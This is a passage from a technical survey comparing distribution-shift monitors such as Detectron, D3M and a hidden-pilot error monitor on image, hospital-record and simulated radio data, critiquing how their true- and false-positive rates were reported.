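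The two batches still aren't equally easy to detect, because a 110-degree rotation is 30 degrees from the nearest training angle, while a 50-degree rotation is only 10 degrees away. An evaluator could correct for this by rotating only some of the digits in the harmful batch to 110 degrees and drawing the rest from the source, choosing the share so that a domain classifier separates both kinds of batch from source data equally well. The evaluator would then use labels to confirm that the diluted shift still lowers accuracy by more than the margin allows, and run the monitor on both kinds of batch with the same batch size and threshold.

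Another way is to keep the shift fixed and change the model. According to *WILDS*, earlier work closed the accuracy gap between hospitals on a variant of the Camelyon17 data by randomly altering the stain colours during training. If a classifier trained this way does as well at hospital 5 as at hospitals 1 to 3, hospital 5's patches are a benign shift for it and a deteriorating shift for an ordinary classifier. A test that compares only the inputs, such as MMD on raw pixels, would raise alarms equally often in both cases, so its true-positive rate would equal its benign-shift false-positive rate. A monitor that tracks harm should raise an alarm only for the ordinary classifier.

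## What true-positive rates have been reported, and can they be compared?

Two papers report true-positive rates for monitors on CIFAR-10.1, Camelyon17-WILDS and UCI Heart Disease. Ginsberg and colleagues compared Detectron with existing detectors, and Nguyen and colleagues later put D3M in a table beside seven of the same monitors. The D3M figures come from an experiment with different rules, and several of the differences favour D3M, which looks roughly level with Detectron in the table.

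### How Ginsberg and colleagues measured the rate

Ginsberg and colleagues calibrated Detectron on 100 source batches at α = 0.05. They then drew 100 random batches from the target data and ran Detectron on each with the same settings. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the percentage of these target batches that triggered an alarm. They repeated this for batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs, and used the same 5% significance level for the other detectors.

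The ± after each of their figures is the standard error of a share estimated from 100 draws,

√(p(1 − p)/100),

where p is the TPR. For p = 0.37 it is 0.048, which they print as ± 0.05. The formula reproduces 80 of the 81 errors in their table. The exception is relative Mahalanobis distance on 20 CIFAR-10.1 images, where they print 0.03 ± 0.03 and the formula gives ± 0.02.

With TPRs near 50%, each measured on 100 batches, two monitors have to differ by about 14 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Detectron's 37% on batches of ten CIFAR-10.1 images is therefore not clearly better than a deep ensemble's 33%. When a monitor flags all 100 batches, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but a monitor with a true rate of 97% would also flag all 100 about one time in twenty.

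The standard error also leaves out the uncertainty in the threshold. Even with 100 independent source batches and a continuous statistic, a threshold set this way has a true false-positive rate between about 2% and 11% in 95% of experiments. The same threshold applies to all 100 target batches, so this error doesn't average out. If the statistic is normally distributed, a monitor with a TPR of 50% at a false-positive rate of exactly 5% could have a TPR anywhere from 36% to 67% at the threshold used. The figures also come from one trained classifier for each task and type of model, so they don't show how much the TPR would change if the classifier were retrained.

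### The reported rates

The table gives TPRs in percent for batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs, in that order.

| Monitor | α | UCI Heart Disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17-WILDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box shift detection | 5% | 13 / 22 / 46 | 7 / 5 / 12 | 16 / 38 / 87 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 5% | 11 / 36 / 66 | 5 / 3 / 4 | 16 / 40 / 89 |
| Deep ensemble, disagreement | 5% | 2 / 0 / 32 | 23 / 40 / 74 | 10 / 11 / 13 |
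| Deep ensemble, entropy | 5% | 13 / 32 / 64 | 33 / 52 / 68 | 14 / 26 / 82 |
| Classifier two-sample test | 5% | 15 / 51 / 98 | 3 / 4 / 4 | 11 / 59 / 59 |
| Deep-kernel MMD | 5% | 9 / 12 / 27 | 24 / 10 / 5 | 42 / 62 / 69 |
| H-divergence | 5% | 15 / 26 / 37 | 2 / 5 / 4 | 3 / 7 / 23 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 5% | 24 / 57 / 82 | 37 / 54 / 83 | 97 / 100 / 96 |
| Detectron, entropy | 5% | 45 / 88 / 100 | 35 / 56 / 92 | 97 / 100 / 100 |
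| D3M | 10% | 38 / 25 / 69 | 40 / 45 / 74 | 89 / 93 / 99 |

Detectron's true-positive rate on Camelyon17-WILDS was 97% with only ten patches, compared with 42% for deep-kernel MMD, the best of the older detectors. Ginsberg and colleagues note that patches from the new hospital have visibly higher contrast, which a rival classifier could probably use to disagree with the deployed model while losing little accuracy on source data. Training the rivals to disagree clearly matters here, since an ordinary ensemble, whose members were trained independently, flagged at most 13% of batches by disagreement at any of the three sizes.

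As on CIFAR-10.1, Detectron must be using more than the number of mistakes in each batch. The monitored classifier misclassified 7% of source patches and 19% of patches from the new hospital. If a pathologist labelled every batch of ten, the lowest alarm threshold that would keep false alarms below 5% is three classifier mistakes. An alarm at that threshold would catch only 29% of the new hospital's batches.

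On CIFAR-10.1, four of the older detectors had true-positive rates between 2% and 12%, close to the 5% expected with no shift. This fits Recht and colleagues' finding that neural networks could hardly tell the old and new images apart. The two deep-ensemble tests did much better, and with batches of 50 the disagreement version came within nine percentage points of Detectron. Comparing several classifiers trained for the same task reveals a shift that comparing the images mostly misses. This is better evidence that disagreement is related to error than the Camelyon17-WILDS result, where images from different hospitals look different anyway.

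On CIFAR-10.1, the TPR of deep-kernel MMD fell from 24% with ten images to 5% with 50, although more data should have raised it. The fall is about four standard errors, so it probably isn't due to chance. Training the kernel on so few images may have made the test raise too many alarms on any batch, shifted or not. Measuring the test's false-positive rate on fresh source batches of ten images would check this.

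On the heart data, the classifier two-sample test caught up with Detectron at about 40 patients, and black-box shift detection, relative Mahalanobis distance and the deep ensemble caught up at about 100. But the rows are not strictly comparable even within this experiment, because Ginsberg and colleagues used boosted decision trees for Detectron and the classifier test, and a small neural network for the other detectors. The two models performed about equally well on source patients, but the network deteriorated far more on target patients. The detectors that monitored the network therefore had a larger drop in performance to detect, yet they raised fewer alarms. Some of the advantage of Detectron and the classifier test may come from the trees, which often suit tabular data better than neural networks do.

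### Monitors that estimate the error

An operator can also use a method for estimating a model's error as a monitor, by comparing the method's estimate for the new batch with its estimates for source batches. Ginsberg and colleagues did this with Projection Norm, which Yu and colleagues published in 2022. This method trains a new network on the deployed model's predictions for the batch, then measures how far the new network's weights are from those of a reference network. A larger distance implies that the deployed model's error is higher.

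On CIFAR-10.1, Projection Norm detected shift in 11%, 17% and 39% of batches of 10, 20 and 50 images, compared with 35%, 56% and 92% for the entropy version of Detectron. Projection Norm's detection rate reached 48% with 100 images, 76% with 200 and 99% with 500. It took at least as much computing time as Detectron.

Ginsberg and colleagues did not test Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) because they regard it as conceptually identical to black-box shift detection for detecting shift. This is debatable, because the two methods test different things. ATC gives each image one confidence score and has an obvious direction to test, since lower confidence implies more errors. Black-box shift detection tests ten class probabilities for a change in either direction, and the Bonferroni correction reduces its power. The ensemble entropy test also uses one score per image, and it detected shift in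 68% of batches of 50 images, compared with 12% for black-box shift detection. The ensemble used five networks, so this result doesn't prove that ATC would have done well, but it is a reason to test it.

### What larger batches add

Nguyen and colleagues also ran D3M on larger batches. With 100 inputs it caught 93% of batches on UCI Heart Disease, 91% on CIFAR-10.1 and 100% on Camelyon17-WILDS. With 200 inputs the rates were 99%, 99% and 100%.

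A rough formula shows how much of this improvement comes from batch size alone. If a monitor's statistic behaves like an average over the batch, then

TPR ≈ Φ(d√m − z),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, m is the batch size, and z is 1.64 for α = 0.05 or 1.28 for α = 0.10. The remaining quantity, d, is how far the shift moves the average input's score, in standard deviations. D3M's 74% on batches of 50 CIFAR-10.1 images implies that d is 0.27. The formula then predicts 34%, 47%, 93% and 99% for batches of 10, 20, 100 and 200. The reported rates are 40%, 45%, 91% and 99%, so the near-perfect score at 200 images is about what the score at 50 would lead one to expect.

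The same formula can be used to compare monitors with different values of α. Solving it for m gives the number of CIFAR-10.1 images each monitor would need for a TPR of 90% at α = 0.05.

| Monitor | d | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detectron, entropy | 0.43 | about 45 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 0.37 | about 65 |
| D3M | 0.27 | about 115 |
| Projection Norm | 0.16 | about 335 |

Each estimate is based on a single reported rate, measured at 100 images for Projection Norm and at 50 for the others, so small differences between the estimates mean little. But D3M appears to need roughly twice as many images as Detectron. A hospital might accept that because D3M is less demanding in use.

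The formula does not fit D3M's results on the heart data, where the TPR fell from 38% to 25% and then rose to 69% as batches grew from 10 to 50 patients. The near-perfect TPR there with 200 patients is also weaker evidence than it looks. The target contains only 323 patients, so two batches of 200 drawn without replacement share about 124 patients on average. A hundred such batches overlap so heavily that a monitor that flags one will probably flag nearly all of them.

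### Two significance levels in one table

Nguyen and colleagues say they fixed α at 0.10 for all experiments, although the captions of two figures on hospital records give 0.05. Their benchmark table has seven rows for other monitors, with nine TPRs in each. All 63 TPRs and their errors match those that Ginsberg and colleagues obtained at α = 0.05, including the one error that the binomial formula doesn't reproduce.

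The H-divergence row also suggests that the results were reused. Nguyen and colleagues describe a version of this test that models the data with Gaussian kernel density estimates, and say they did not explore variational autoencoders. Ginsberg and colleagues did use variational autoencoders, yet the nine results are identical in both papers. The rows were almost certainly carried over from the earlier paper. Reusing published results is normal, but these allowed 5% false alarms, while D3M had a limit of 10%.

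The difference in α favours D3M. Under the normal approximation, raising α from 0.05 to 0.10 would increase the TPR of Detectron's disagreement version from 24% to about 37% on batches of ten heart patients. D3M's 38% is the highest figure in that column of its table, but this adjustment would remove almost all of its lead. On CIFAR-10.1, Detectron's 37%, 54% and 83% would become about 51%, 68% and 91%, compared with D3M's 40%, 45% and 74%. The approximation won't be exact for either monitor, but the direction of the adjustment is certain because a higher α can't lower a monitor's TPR.

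### Two meanings of ±

In Nguyen and colleagues' table, the ± for D3M is a standard deviation over ten runs with different random seeds. In each run, they trained the model, calibrated the monitor and tested it on 100 target batches. They describe the ± for the other monitors the same way, but those values are binomial standard errors from the earlier paper, which measure only the variation from the choice of batches for one trained classifier.

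On batches of 50 heart patients, D3M's true-positive rate was 69% ± 33 (mean ± standard deviation across runs). Choosing 100 random batches would by itself give a standard deviation of about 5 points, so almost all the spread must come from retraining the model and recalibrating the monitor. On batches of 20, the rate was 25% ± 28, and a standard deviation larger than the mean implies that some runs caught very few batches while others caught many.

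The mismatch makes D3M look worse. Nobody retrained the other methods ten times, so the table doesn't support Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that D3M is noisier than the others. If Ginsberg and colleagues had retrained that many times, their figures might have varied widely too, particularly on a dataset with only 358 training patients.

The standard deviation is the right measure for a hospital that will train and calibrate one copy of D3M, since it shows how far that copy's true-positive rate might be from the average. The uncertainty in the average is given by the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by √10. For the 69% rate, the standard error is about 10 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 45% to 93%. The apparent fall from 38% with batches of 10 to 25% with batches of 20 is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it may well be chance.

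### The missing versions

The D3M table includes the disagreement version of Detectron but omits the entropy version, which matched or beat the disagreement version in eight of nine comparisons. This omission favours D3M, which has the highest rate in three of the table's nine columns, those for ten heart patients, ten CIFAR-10.1 images and 50 Camelyon17-WILDS patches. If the entropy version were included, D3M would lead only on ten CIFAR-10.1 images, where it has 40% at α = 0.10 against 37% for the disagreement version at α = 0.05.

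There is a reasonable case for comparing D3M with the disagreement version, because both use a disagreement rate as their test statistic, so the comparison isolates the effect of sampling rivals instead of training them. But a hospital choosing a monitor would want to know how D3M compares with the better version, which Ginsberg and colleagues recommended.

The table also omits the disagreement version of the deep ensemble. On batches of 50 CIFAR-10.1 images, this simple method had a true-positive rate of 74%, the same as D3M's, with α set half as high. It did much worse than D3M on the other two datasets, so the omission hides a close competitor only on CIFAR-10.1.

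### Discarded runs

Nguyen and colleagues say in their paper and on their project page that the D3M results average only runs with an in-distribution false-positive rate below α. They measured this rate on source data not used to train or calibrate the monitor, and kept starting new runs until ten met this threshold.

Discarding the runs that fail the check probably lowers D3M's average TPR. A run fails when its threshold is too low, and a low threshold also flags more deteriorating batches.

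The check is also stricter than its 10% limit suggests. If it used 100 source batches, ten or more alarms would rule a run out, so a run with an underlying false-positive rate of exactly 10% would fail about 55% of the time. The surviving runs probably have an average rate somewhat below 10%, which offsets part of the advantage from the higher α. The size of this offset depends on the rates the ten runs achieved.

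The selection does make D3M look more reliable than it is. Ten passes in 11 attempts would indicate a much more reliable monitor than ten passes in 100. A small calibration set makes failures more likely, because its patients may differ by chance from other source patients. If an operator repeatedly draws calibration batches from a pool of 120 patients and sets α at 0.10, a statistic that behaves like an average would have an expected false-positive rate on fresh source patients of about 11% with batches of 10, 14% with batches of 50 and 22% with batches of 200. Drawing more batches from the same 120 patients would not lower these rates.

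A hospital can run the same check, because the check needs only unlabelled source data. The selected results are therefore a fair guide to how a monitor that has passed will perform, but not to how D3M will perform if someone calibrates it once and switches it on without checking it.

### Settings chosen with the answer in view

Nguyen and colleagues chose D3M's settings partly to get a high TPR on the same shift they used for the reported results. This biases the reported TPR upwards compared with what a hospital could expect, because a hospital would have no example of the shift to tune on.

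They ran ten new cycles of training and calibration after the search. This should remove most of the luck in picking whichever setting had a good run, but not the advantage of settings that suit a particular target. For example, the higher temperature on Camelyon17-WILDS may suit hospital 5. The search covered each batch size separately, but the published tables list one configuration per dataset, so they don't show how much the best settings varied.

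Detectron has fewer settings to tune, and Ginsberg and colleagues report that their weight on disagreement needed no tuning. But they also had some access to the target, since they studied the effect of training time on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 together. They suggest that an operator may tune Detectron on either the deployment batch or a source batch, as long as the same algorithm then runs on both. Tuning on the deployment batch could cause false alarms. If the operator picks the training time that produces the most disagreement on that batch, but does not do the same for the calibration batches, even an unshifted batch may exceed the threshold. For a fair comparison, the operator would have to repeat the search for every calibration batch.

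### Different classifiers under the monitors

The two papers also used different deployed classifiers. On CIFAR-10, Ginsberg and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, for 200 epochs, while Nguyen and colleagues trained a convolutional network for ten epochs. On Camelyon17-WILDS, Nguyen and colleagues kept a pretrained ResNet-34 fixed and trained only the Bayesian last layer, for two epochs. On the heart data, Nguyen and colleagues monitored a small neural network, while Ginsberg and colleagues monitored boosted trees.

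The difference in classifiers could bias the comparison either way. A monitor may more easily detect a shift that causes a larger drop in the classifier's accuracy. But a weaker classifier may also disagree more often with the alternative classifiers on source data, which raises the threshold and makes a shift harder to detect. Separating the effect of the monitoring method from that of the classifier would require running both monitors on the same classifier.

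Detectron appears to have higher power than D3M on CIFAR-10.1, where it leads in two of the three columns despite its stricter α. On Camelyon17-WILDS, both monitors detect the shift nearly every time with 20 or more patches. On the heart data, D3M's results at small batch sizes vary too much between runs to rank it meaningfully.

### Detection in aerial photographs

Results can vary with the classifier and the target dataset even when one team runs every test. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested open-source detectors on aerial photographs of scenes such as coastlines. They trained three image classifiers on the RESISC45 dataset and used two other datasets, AID and UCMerced, as targets. Each comparison included only the classes that RESISC45 shared with the target.

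All three classifiers lost accuracy. ResNet-18 lost 9.3 percentage points on AID and 13.8 on UCMerced. ResNet-50 lost 6.7 and 10.3, and ViT-B/16, a transformer, lost 4.6 and 7.4. ResNet-18 therefore lost about twice as much accuracy as ViT-B/16 from the same change of collection.

Almansour and Tonguz divided the target images into separate windows of 16, 32 or 64 and applied eight detectors, four from the library Alibi Detect and four from NannyML, to the features just before each classifier's final layer. They report the share of shifted windows on which a detector found a significant change, which is the TPR when the shift is deteriorating. With ResNet-18 and UCMerced, this share generally rose with window size, but by very different amounts across detectors. The Cramér–von Mises test, a relative of the KS test that adds up the gaps between two cumulative distributions, had a consistently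 high rate even with 16 images. NannyML's test based on Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between distributions, had a low rate with small windows that rose as the windows grew.

The same detector could also perform differently with another classifier or target, so a hospital or drone operator can't expect a window size that worked in one experiment to give the same TPR elsewhere.

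Ranking the detectors requires their false-positive rates on unshifted windows from RESISC45 as well as their detection rates on shifted windows, because a detector with a low threshold will flag most windows of any size, shifted or not. The number of windows also limits precision. UCMerced contains 2,100 images, enough for at most 32 separate windows of 64, and a detection rate near 50% based on 32 windows has a standard error of about 9 points. Ginsberg and colleagues had to use each image in CIFAR-10.1 two or three times to get 100 batches of 50 from its 2,000 images.

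Almansour and Tonguz also tried six methods that score one image at a time. With ResNet-18 and UCMerced, the best had an AUROC of 0.77, and all six had false-positive rates of 83% to 88% at a TPR of 95%. These scores are nearly useless for judging a single photograph, but averaging them over a window could work well. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.77 corresponds to a d of about 1.06, and the batch-size formula then gives a TPR above 99% for 16 independent images at α = 0.05. This d is more than twice that of any monitor in the CIFAR-10.1 comparison, so a high detection rate is much easier to achieve on these aerial photographs than on CIFAR-10.1.

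### What a comparable result would include

Two TPRs can be compared directly only if the monitors had the same false-positive rate. Researchers should state α, the batch size and the false-positive rate that each monitor achieved on source batches not used for calibration. If the achieved rates differ, an ROC curve or a set of TPRs at several values of α would allow a fair comparison. Researchers should also report the deployed classifier's performance on both distributions, to show how large a drop the monitor had to detect.

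The rules for choosing settings and discarding runs matter just as much. In Camelyon17-WILDS, researchers could avoid tuning on the test shift by choosing settings on hospital 4, which the benchmark sets aside for this purpose, and reporting the TPR on hospital 5. If they discard runs that raise too many false alarms, they should say how many they discarded and give the results with and without those runs.

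A TPR needs two separate uncertainty figures, one for the variation between batches with a fixed monitor and one for the variation between monitors after retraining and recalibration. For D3M on 50 heart patients, these are about 5 and 33 percentage points. With only ten runs, researchers could report all ten TPRs. A hospital could then see whether a 69% average came from ten mediocre monitors or from seven good ones and three that hardly ever raised an alarm.

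Two monitors should also be tested on the same classifier and the same batches, which makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose one monitor flags 60 of 100 batches and another flags 50. If they were tested on separate sets of batches, the ten-point gap could easily be chance. But if both were tested on the same 100 batches, and the first flagged everything the second did plus ten more, then all ten disagreements went the same way. If the monitors were equally powerful, ten disagreements would all go the same way only about once in 500 experiments.

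## How often do monitors raise alarms on shifts known to be benign?

Measuring the false-positive rate on benign shifts requires data that has actually shifted and enough labels to show that the shift did no harm. CIFAR-10.1, Camelyon17-WILDS and UCI Heart Disease provide only harmful shifts, so they can't be used to measure this rate. Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on hospital records that provided both benign and deteriorating shifts. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (Darabi, Jalali and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a different kind of monitor on both types of shift in simulated radio channels.

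### Predicting deaths in seven hospitals

The hospital data come from the General Medicine Inpatient Initiative (GEMINI), which collects records of patients in general internal medicine. Nguyen and colleagues used records from more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. Their model predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days, using 900 features, including age, sex, diagnosis codes, and test results and vital signs from the first 48 hours after admission.

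They ran two experiments, each with its own model and with batches of 200 patients. In the first, they trained the model on patients from before July 2017, validated it on the second half of that year, and then applied it to each half-year from 2018 to 2021. In the second, they trained the model only on patients aged 18 to 52. They tested it on mixtures of other patients from that age group and patients over 85, raising the share of over-85s from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points.

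The first model's AUROC hardly changed over the four years, so Nguyen and colleagues count the half-years as benign shifts. The second model's AUROC fell clearly as the share of over-85s grew, so those mixtures count as deteriorating shifts. One sentence in the appendix reverses these labels, but this is almost certainly a mistake, because the main text, the figure captions and the appendix's description of the dataset all contradict it.

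Nguyen and colleagues plot the alarm rates but do not tabulate them. They report that D3M's rate stayed low throughout the half-years, while deep-kernel MMD and relative Mahalanobis distance had elevated rates. On their project page, they add that two other tests, which fit normal distributions to the source and deployment patients and measure the distance between the distributions, also often raised alarms. On the age mixtures, every method detected the shift, and D3M's alarm rate rose with the share of over-85s.

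The text and the figure captions give different values of α, so it isn't clear which alarm rates count as low. An alarm rate of 8% would be within the limit if α is 0.10 but above it if α is 0.05.

As in the benchmark experiments, Nguyen and colleagues kept only those D3M runs whose false-positive rate on fresh source data was below 10%. This rule probably lowered D3M's true-positive rate on the benchmarks, but here it favours D3M because it removes runs with too low a threshold, which raise more false alarms on benign shifts as well as on source data. They describe the rule only for D3M, so it may explain part of the gap between D3M and the other detectors.

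### How the half-years came to count as benign

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the shift was benign because the model's AUROC "surprisingly" had not dropped in the later half-years. They had not set a tolerated loss in advance.

A small loss in AUROC would be hard to detect in these data. The second half of 2021 has 7,396 patients, of whom about 218 (2.95%) died. With that many deaths and an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.90, a standard approximation gives a standard error of about 0.015, so a true loss of 0.02 could easily go unnoticed in that half-year.

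The choice of AUROC matters more. The first half of 2020 is benign by AUROC, but it is probably a deteriorating shift by the definition in D3M's theory, which compares error rates. The death rate rose from 3.49% in the second half of 2019 to 4.50% in the first half of 2020, when COVID-19 arrived. Because deaths are so rare, a model that predicts the likelier outcome will predict survival for nearly everyone, and its error rate will be close to the death rate. Its error rate would therefore have risen by about one percentage point, or 29% in relative terms, even if it ranked patients by risk as well as before. Under the error-rate definition, D3M's lack of an alarm would then probably count as a missed detection.

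AUROC is still a sensible measure for a hospital that uses the model to decide which patients to watch most closely, because that decision depends on the order of the predicted risks. But a hospital that acts on the size of the risks, for example by calling a specialist whenever the predicted risk exceeds 10%, would also need to know whether those risks were still calibrated.

### Selective, or only less sensitive?

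D3M raised alarms on the age mixtures but not on the half-years. We would expect this from a monitor that tracks harm, but a general shift detector with a high threshold could produce the same pattern. Patients admitted in 2019 differ from those admitted in 2017 far less than people over 85 differ from people under 52, so such a detector might miss the change between years and still detect the difference in age.

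D3M's results on other data are some evidence against this explanation. With the same batch size of 200, it flagged 99% of batches from CIFAR-10.1, a shift so subtle that most general detectors barely responded to it in batches of 50. So D3M can detect some small shifts. But that result comes from another model and another kind of data, so it doesn't show how sensitive D3M is to small harmful changes in hospital records. A direct test would be to run D3M on a mixture with just enough over-85s to lower the AUROC by more than chance, provided that this mixture was no easier for a domain classifier to detect than the half-years.

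The age experiment also can't show which aspect of the older patients D3M responded to. D3M draws random labels from the model's probabilities and counts how many differ from the model's predictions. When the model predicts survival for nearly everyone, nearly all of these differences are patients whose random label is death. D3M is in effect simulating the deaths in each batch 5,000 times and recording the highest count.

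If the predicted risks are roughly right, that count will rise whenever the patients are sicker. The death rate was 0.82% among patients aged 18 to 52 and 7.82% among those over 85, so a batch of 200 would average about 1.6 deaths in the younger group and 15.6 in the older one. D3M could therefore raise an alarm on a batch of over-85s because the model correctly gives them higher risks, even if the model ranks them well. A useful control would be a group of sicker patients on whom the AUROC holds steady. If D3M raised alarms on them too, its alarms on the over-85s would be weak evidence that it had detected the loss of AUROC.

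### Radio channels with a known error

The radio experiment includes large changes that were harmless, as well as familiar conditions that caused harm. A phone's signal reaches a base station along several paths, which distort it. The station has to estimate this distortion, called the channel, before it can decode the data. To make this possible, the phone sends some symbols that the station already knows, called pilots. The station compares the received pilots with the known ones to get a noisy measurement of the channel at a few points, and a neural network estimates the rest. Darabi and colleagues monitored a small network, with 0.75 million parameters, trained on a variety of simulated channels.

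Their monitor estimates the network's error as follows.

1. Hide a quarter of the pilots from the network.
2. Have the network estimate the channel at the hidden points from the remaining pilots.
3. Compute the average squared difference between these estimates and the noisy measurements at the same points.
4. Subtract the variance of the measurement noise, which the station estimates from parts of the spectrum where the phone sends nothing.
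5. Average the result over a window of 20 transmission slots and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

If e is the network's error at a hidden point and n is the noise in the measurement there, the squared difference is

|e − n|² = |e|² − 2Re(e\*n) + |n|².

The network had no access to the hidden measurement, so n is independent of e and the middle term averages to zero. The average squared difference is therefore the average squared error plus the noise variance. If the average squared difference is 0.95 and the noise variance is 0.90, the estimated squared error is 0.05.

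The pilots used for scoring must be hidden from the estimators. Darabi and colleagues also used pilots to decide whether the network or a conventional estimator was more accurate, in 130 combinations of channel and noise level. With hidden pilots, they chose correctly in 124 combinations. When they scored both estimators on pilots the estimators had already used, the conventional one looked better in 129, including 39 of the 40 in which the network was more accurate.

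A hidden pilot is a noisy measurement of the quantity the network predicts, so it serves as a noisy label. The impossibility results for unlabelled data therefore don't apply to this monitor, even though Darabi and colleagues call the method label-free because it doesn't need the true channel.

### Alarm rates on harmful and benign channels

Darabi and colleagues tested ten types of channel at 13 noise levels, with at least 60 windows for each combination. The source condition was CDL-A, one of the standard channel profiles that the mobile industry uses in simulations. They counted a channel as benign if the network's mean squared error on it was at most 1.2 times the error on CDL-A at the same noise level, and as harmful if it was at least 1.5 times. Cases in between count towards neither rate, which makes the two groups easier to separate.

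The paper's monitor had a 5% false-positive rate on CDL-A. So did two general shift detectors, one that looks for changes in the network's inputs (input drift) and one that looks for changes in its internal activations (activation drift).

| Monitor | Alarms on harmful windows | Alarms on benign windows | Alarms on benign windows, averaged in fives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on hidden pilots | 82% | 9% | 8% |
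| Activation drift | 58% | 34% | 60% |
| Input drift | 38% | 31% | 53% |

If harmful and benign windows were equally common, 90% of the error monitor's alarms would be for harmful windows, compared with 63% for activation drift and 55% for input drift, which is only slightly above the 50% expected from random alarms. CDL-A is benign by the definition above. If the benign group includes its windows, the false-alarm rates on benign channels that had actually shifted are somewhat higher than the table shows.

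The results for individual channels show why the general detectors did badly. The network was not trained on the CDL-E profile, but its error there was 0.99 to 1.09 times its error on CDL-A. Activation drift still raised an alarm on 59% of CDL-E windows. Input drift raised an alarm on 43% of windows from CDL-D, where the network was more accurate than on CDL-A, but on only 13% of windows from a version of CDL-A with longer echoes, where the network's error was much higher.

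The network had been fine-tuned on CDL-B, yet at most noise levels its error there was more than 1.5 times its error on CDL-A, so a familiar channel could still be harmful. Changing the threshold cannot correct a detector that responds more strongly to a harmless channel than to a harmful one. This experiment is better evidence than the hospital experiment because a monitor can't succeed here merely by ignoring small changes.

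False alarms also increased estimation error. Darabi and colleagues simulated a station that switches between the network and the conventional estimator based on a monitor's output. With activation drift as the monitor, the station's error was in the worst case 21.3 decibels above that of the better estimator, or about 135 times as high. They attribute this to the detector treating unfamiliar channels as harmful errors. When the station instead chose the estimator with the lower error on hidden pilots, the worst-case gap was below 1.3 decibels, a factor of about 1.35.

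### Why averaging made the drift detectors worse

Averaging a monitor's statistic over several windows can lower or raise its false-alarm rate, depending on the monitor. With averaging over five windows, the error monitor's alarm rate on benign channels fell from 9% to 8%, and its detection rate on harmful channels rose from 82% to 96%. But averaging pushed the benign alarm rates of the two drift detectors above 50%.

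On an unfamiliar but harmless channel, the network's activations differ from those on CDL-A in every window. Averaging five windows leaves this offset from the source value unchanged but reduces the standard deviation by a factor of √5. Recalibrating the detector to a 5% false-positive rate on source averages therefore moves the threshold closer to the source value, and more of the benign averages exceed it.

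For a statistic that is normally distributed with the same spread on both channels, the formula used earlier for batch size gives an alarm rate of Φ(d√k − 1.64) with k windows, where d is the offset in standard deviations of a single window. If a benign channel triggers an alarm in 59% of single windows, d is about 1.87, and the alarm rate with five windows would be above 99%. The overall rates rose less, to 60% and 53%, probably because they combine channels that the detectors clearly distinguish from CDL-A with others that they don't.

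The error monitor measures a quantity that hardly changes on a benign channel, so d is close to zero and averaging has little effect. Its 9% false-positive rate may be partly due to the definition of benign, which includes channels with error up to 20% higher than on CDL-A. If the monitor correctly detects an increase within that limit, its alarm still counts as a false positive.

Larger batches of hospital records would likewise increase a general detector's false alarms on the harmless half-years. They could also increase D3M's false alarms if the disagreement rate shifts slightly for reasons unrelated to harm. Nguyen and colleagues used only one batch size on these records, so they did not test either effect.

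### Mean squared error and failed transmissions

Darabi and colleagues knew the true channel in every simulation, so they could measure the network's error exactly. But mean squared error turned out to be a poor guide to whether the data arrive, which is what matters to a phone user. In a simulation that switched between several channels, 33 to 39% of data blocks failed when the estimator with the lower estimated error was chosen. With the conventional estimator throughout, 16 to 17% would have failed, although its mean squared error was higher.

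This happened because an error's effect depends on its direction as well as its size. The receiver uses the estimated channel to combine the signals from its antennas, and an error that points along the true channel does the most damage. On CDL-A at one noise level, 58% of the energy in the network's errors lay in that direction, compared with 9% for the conventional estimator.

Some channels that count as benign by mean squared error may therefore be harmful by block error rate, and vice versa. The 82% and 9% rates show that the monitor tracks mean squared error well, but not how often it would raise a false alarm if harm were defined as failed transmissions.

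The monitor also depends on a good estimate of the noise. When Darabi and colleagues made the station underestimate the noise variance by half, the smallest increase in error it could detect rose from a factor of about 1.2 to more than 3.

### How far these rates carry over

A monitor's false-positive rate on benign shifts depends on the shift. Activation drift raised an alarm on 34% of benign windows overall but on 59% of those from CDL-E, so a base station that mostly served channels like CDL-E would have a false-alarm rate far above the average. That average depends on which channels the researchers chose to simulate and in what proportions.

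The number of batches can make such results look more certain than they are. The hospital records provide eight half-years. Suppose D3M's alarm rate was acceptable in all eight, and that they were independent examples of benign shift. A monitor that fails on 31% of benign shifts would still pass all eight about one time in twenty. In fact, the half-years are not independent, because they follow one another in the same seven hospitals and involve the same trained models. Drawing more batches from each half-year makes the estimated alarm rate for that half-year more precise, but provides no information about a new laboratory machine or an eighth hospital.

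The radio results are similarly limited because they come from one trained network, and Darabi and colleagues reused the same simulated channels at all 13 noise levels. The 59% for CDL-E comes from 780 windows but only 60 separate sets of channels, so its standard error could be from 2 to 6 percentage points.

The finding most likely to hold elsewhere is that general detectors often raise alarms on benign shifts. They did so on hospital records and radio channels, as they had in the earlier experiments on earnings data and on chest X-rays from before and after COVID-19. This is also expected in theory, because these tests are built to detect any difference. There is much less evidence for the low false-alarm rates of D3M and the error monitor. CALD, which is also designed to detect harmful shifts rather than any shift, raised no alarms on the earnings data but raised false alarms on some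 other benign shifts, so good results on one dataset don't reliably predict good results on another.

The error monitor's results are especially hard to transfer to a tumour classifier, because no part of an unlabelled patch gives a noisy measurement of the diagnosis. The nearest equivalent in a hospital is an outcome that becomes known later. In the GEMINI task, the hospital learns after two weeks whether each patient survived. At the admission rates in the dataset, an average hospital would take two to five weeks to collect a batch of 200, so D3M's warning would come at about the same time as the first outcomes or later.

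Even with those outcomes, the hospital would need many batches of 200 to confirm or dismiss an alarm. Each batch contains about seven deaths, so the standard error on its AUROC is 0.08 to 0.09.

Old records are more useful for measuring false alarms in advance. A hospital can apply its model to past periods with known outcomes, select the periods in which performance held up, and run the monitor on batches from them. The resulting alarm rate covers only the kinds of benign change the hospital has already experienced, but it applies to the hospital's own patients and model.

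## How large a loss should count as deterioration?

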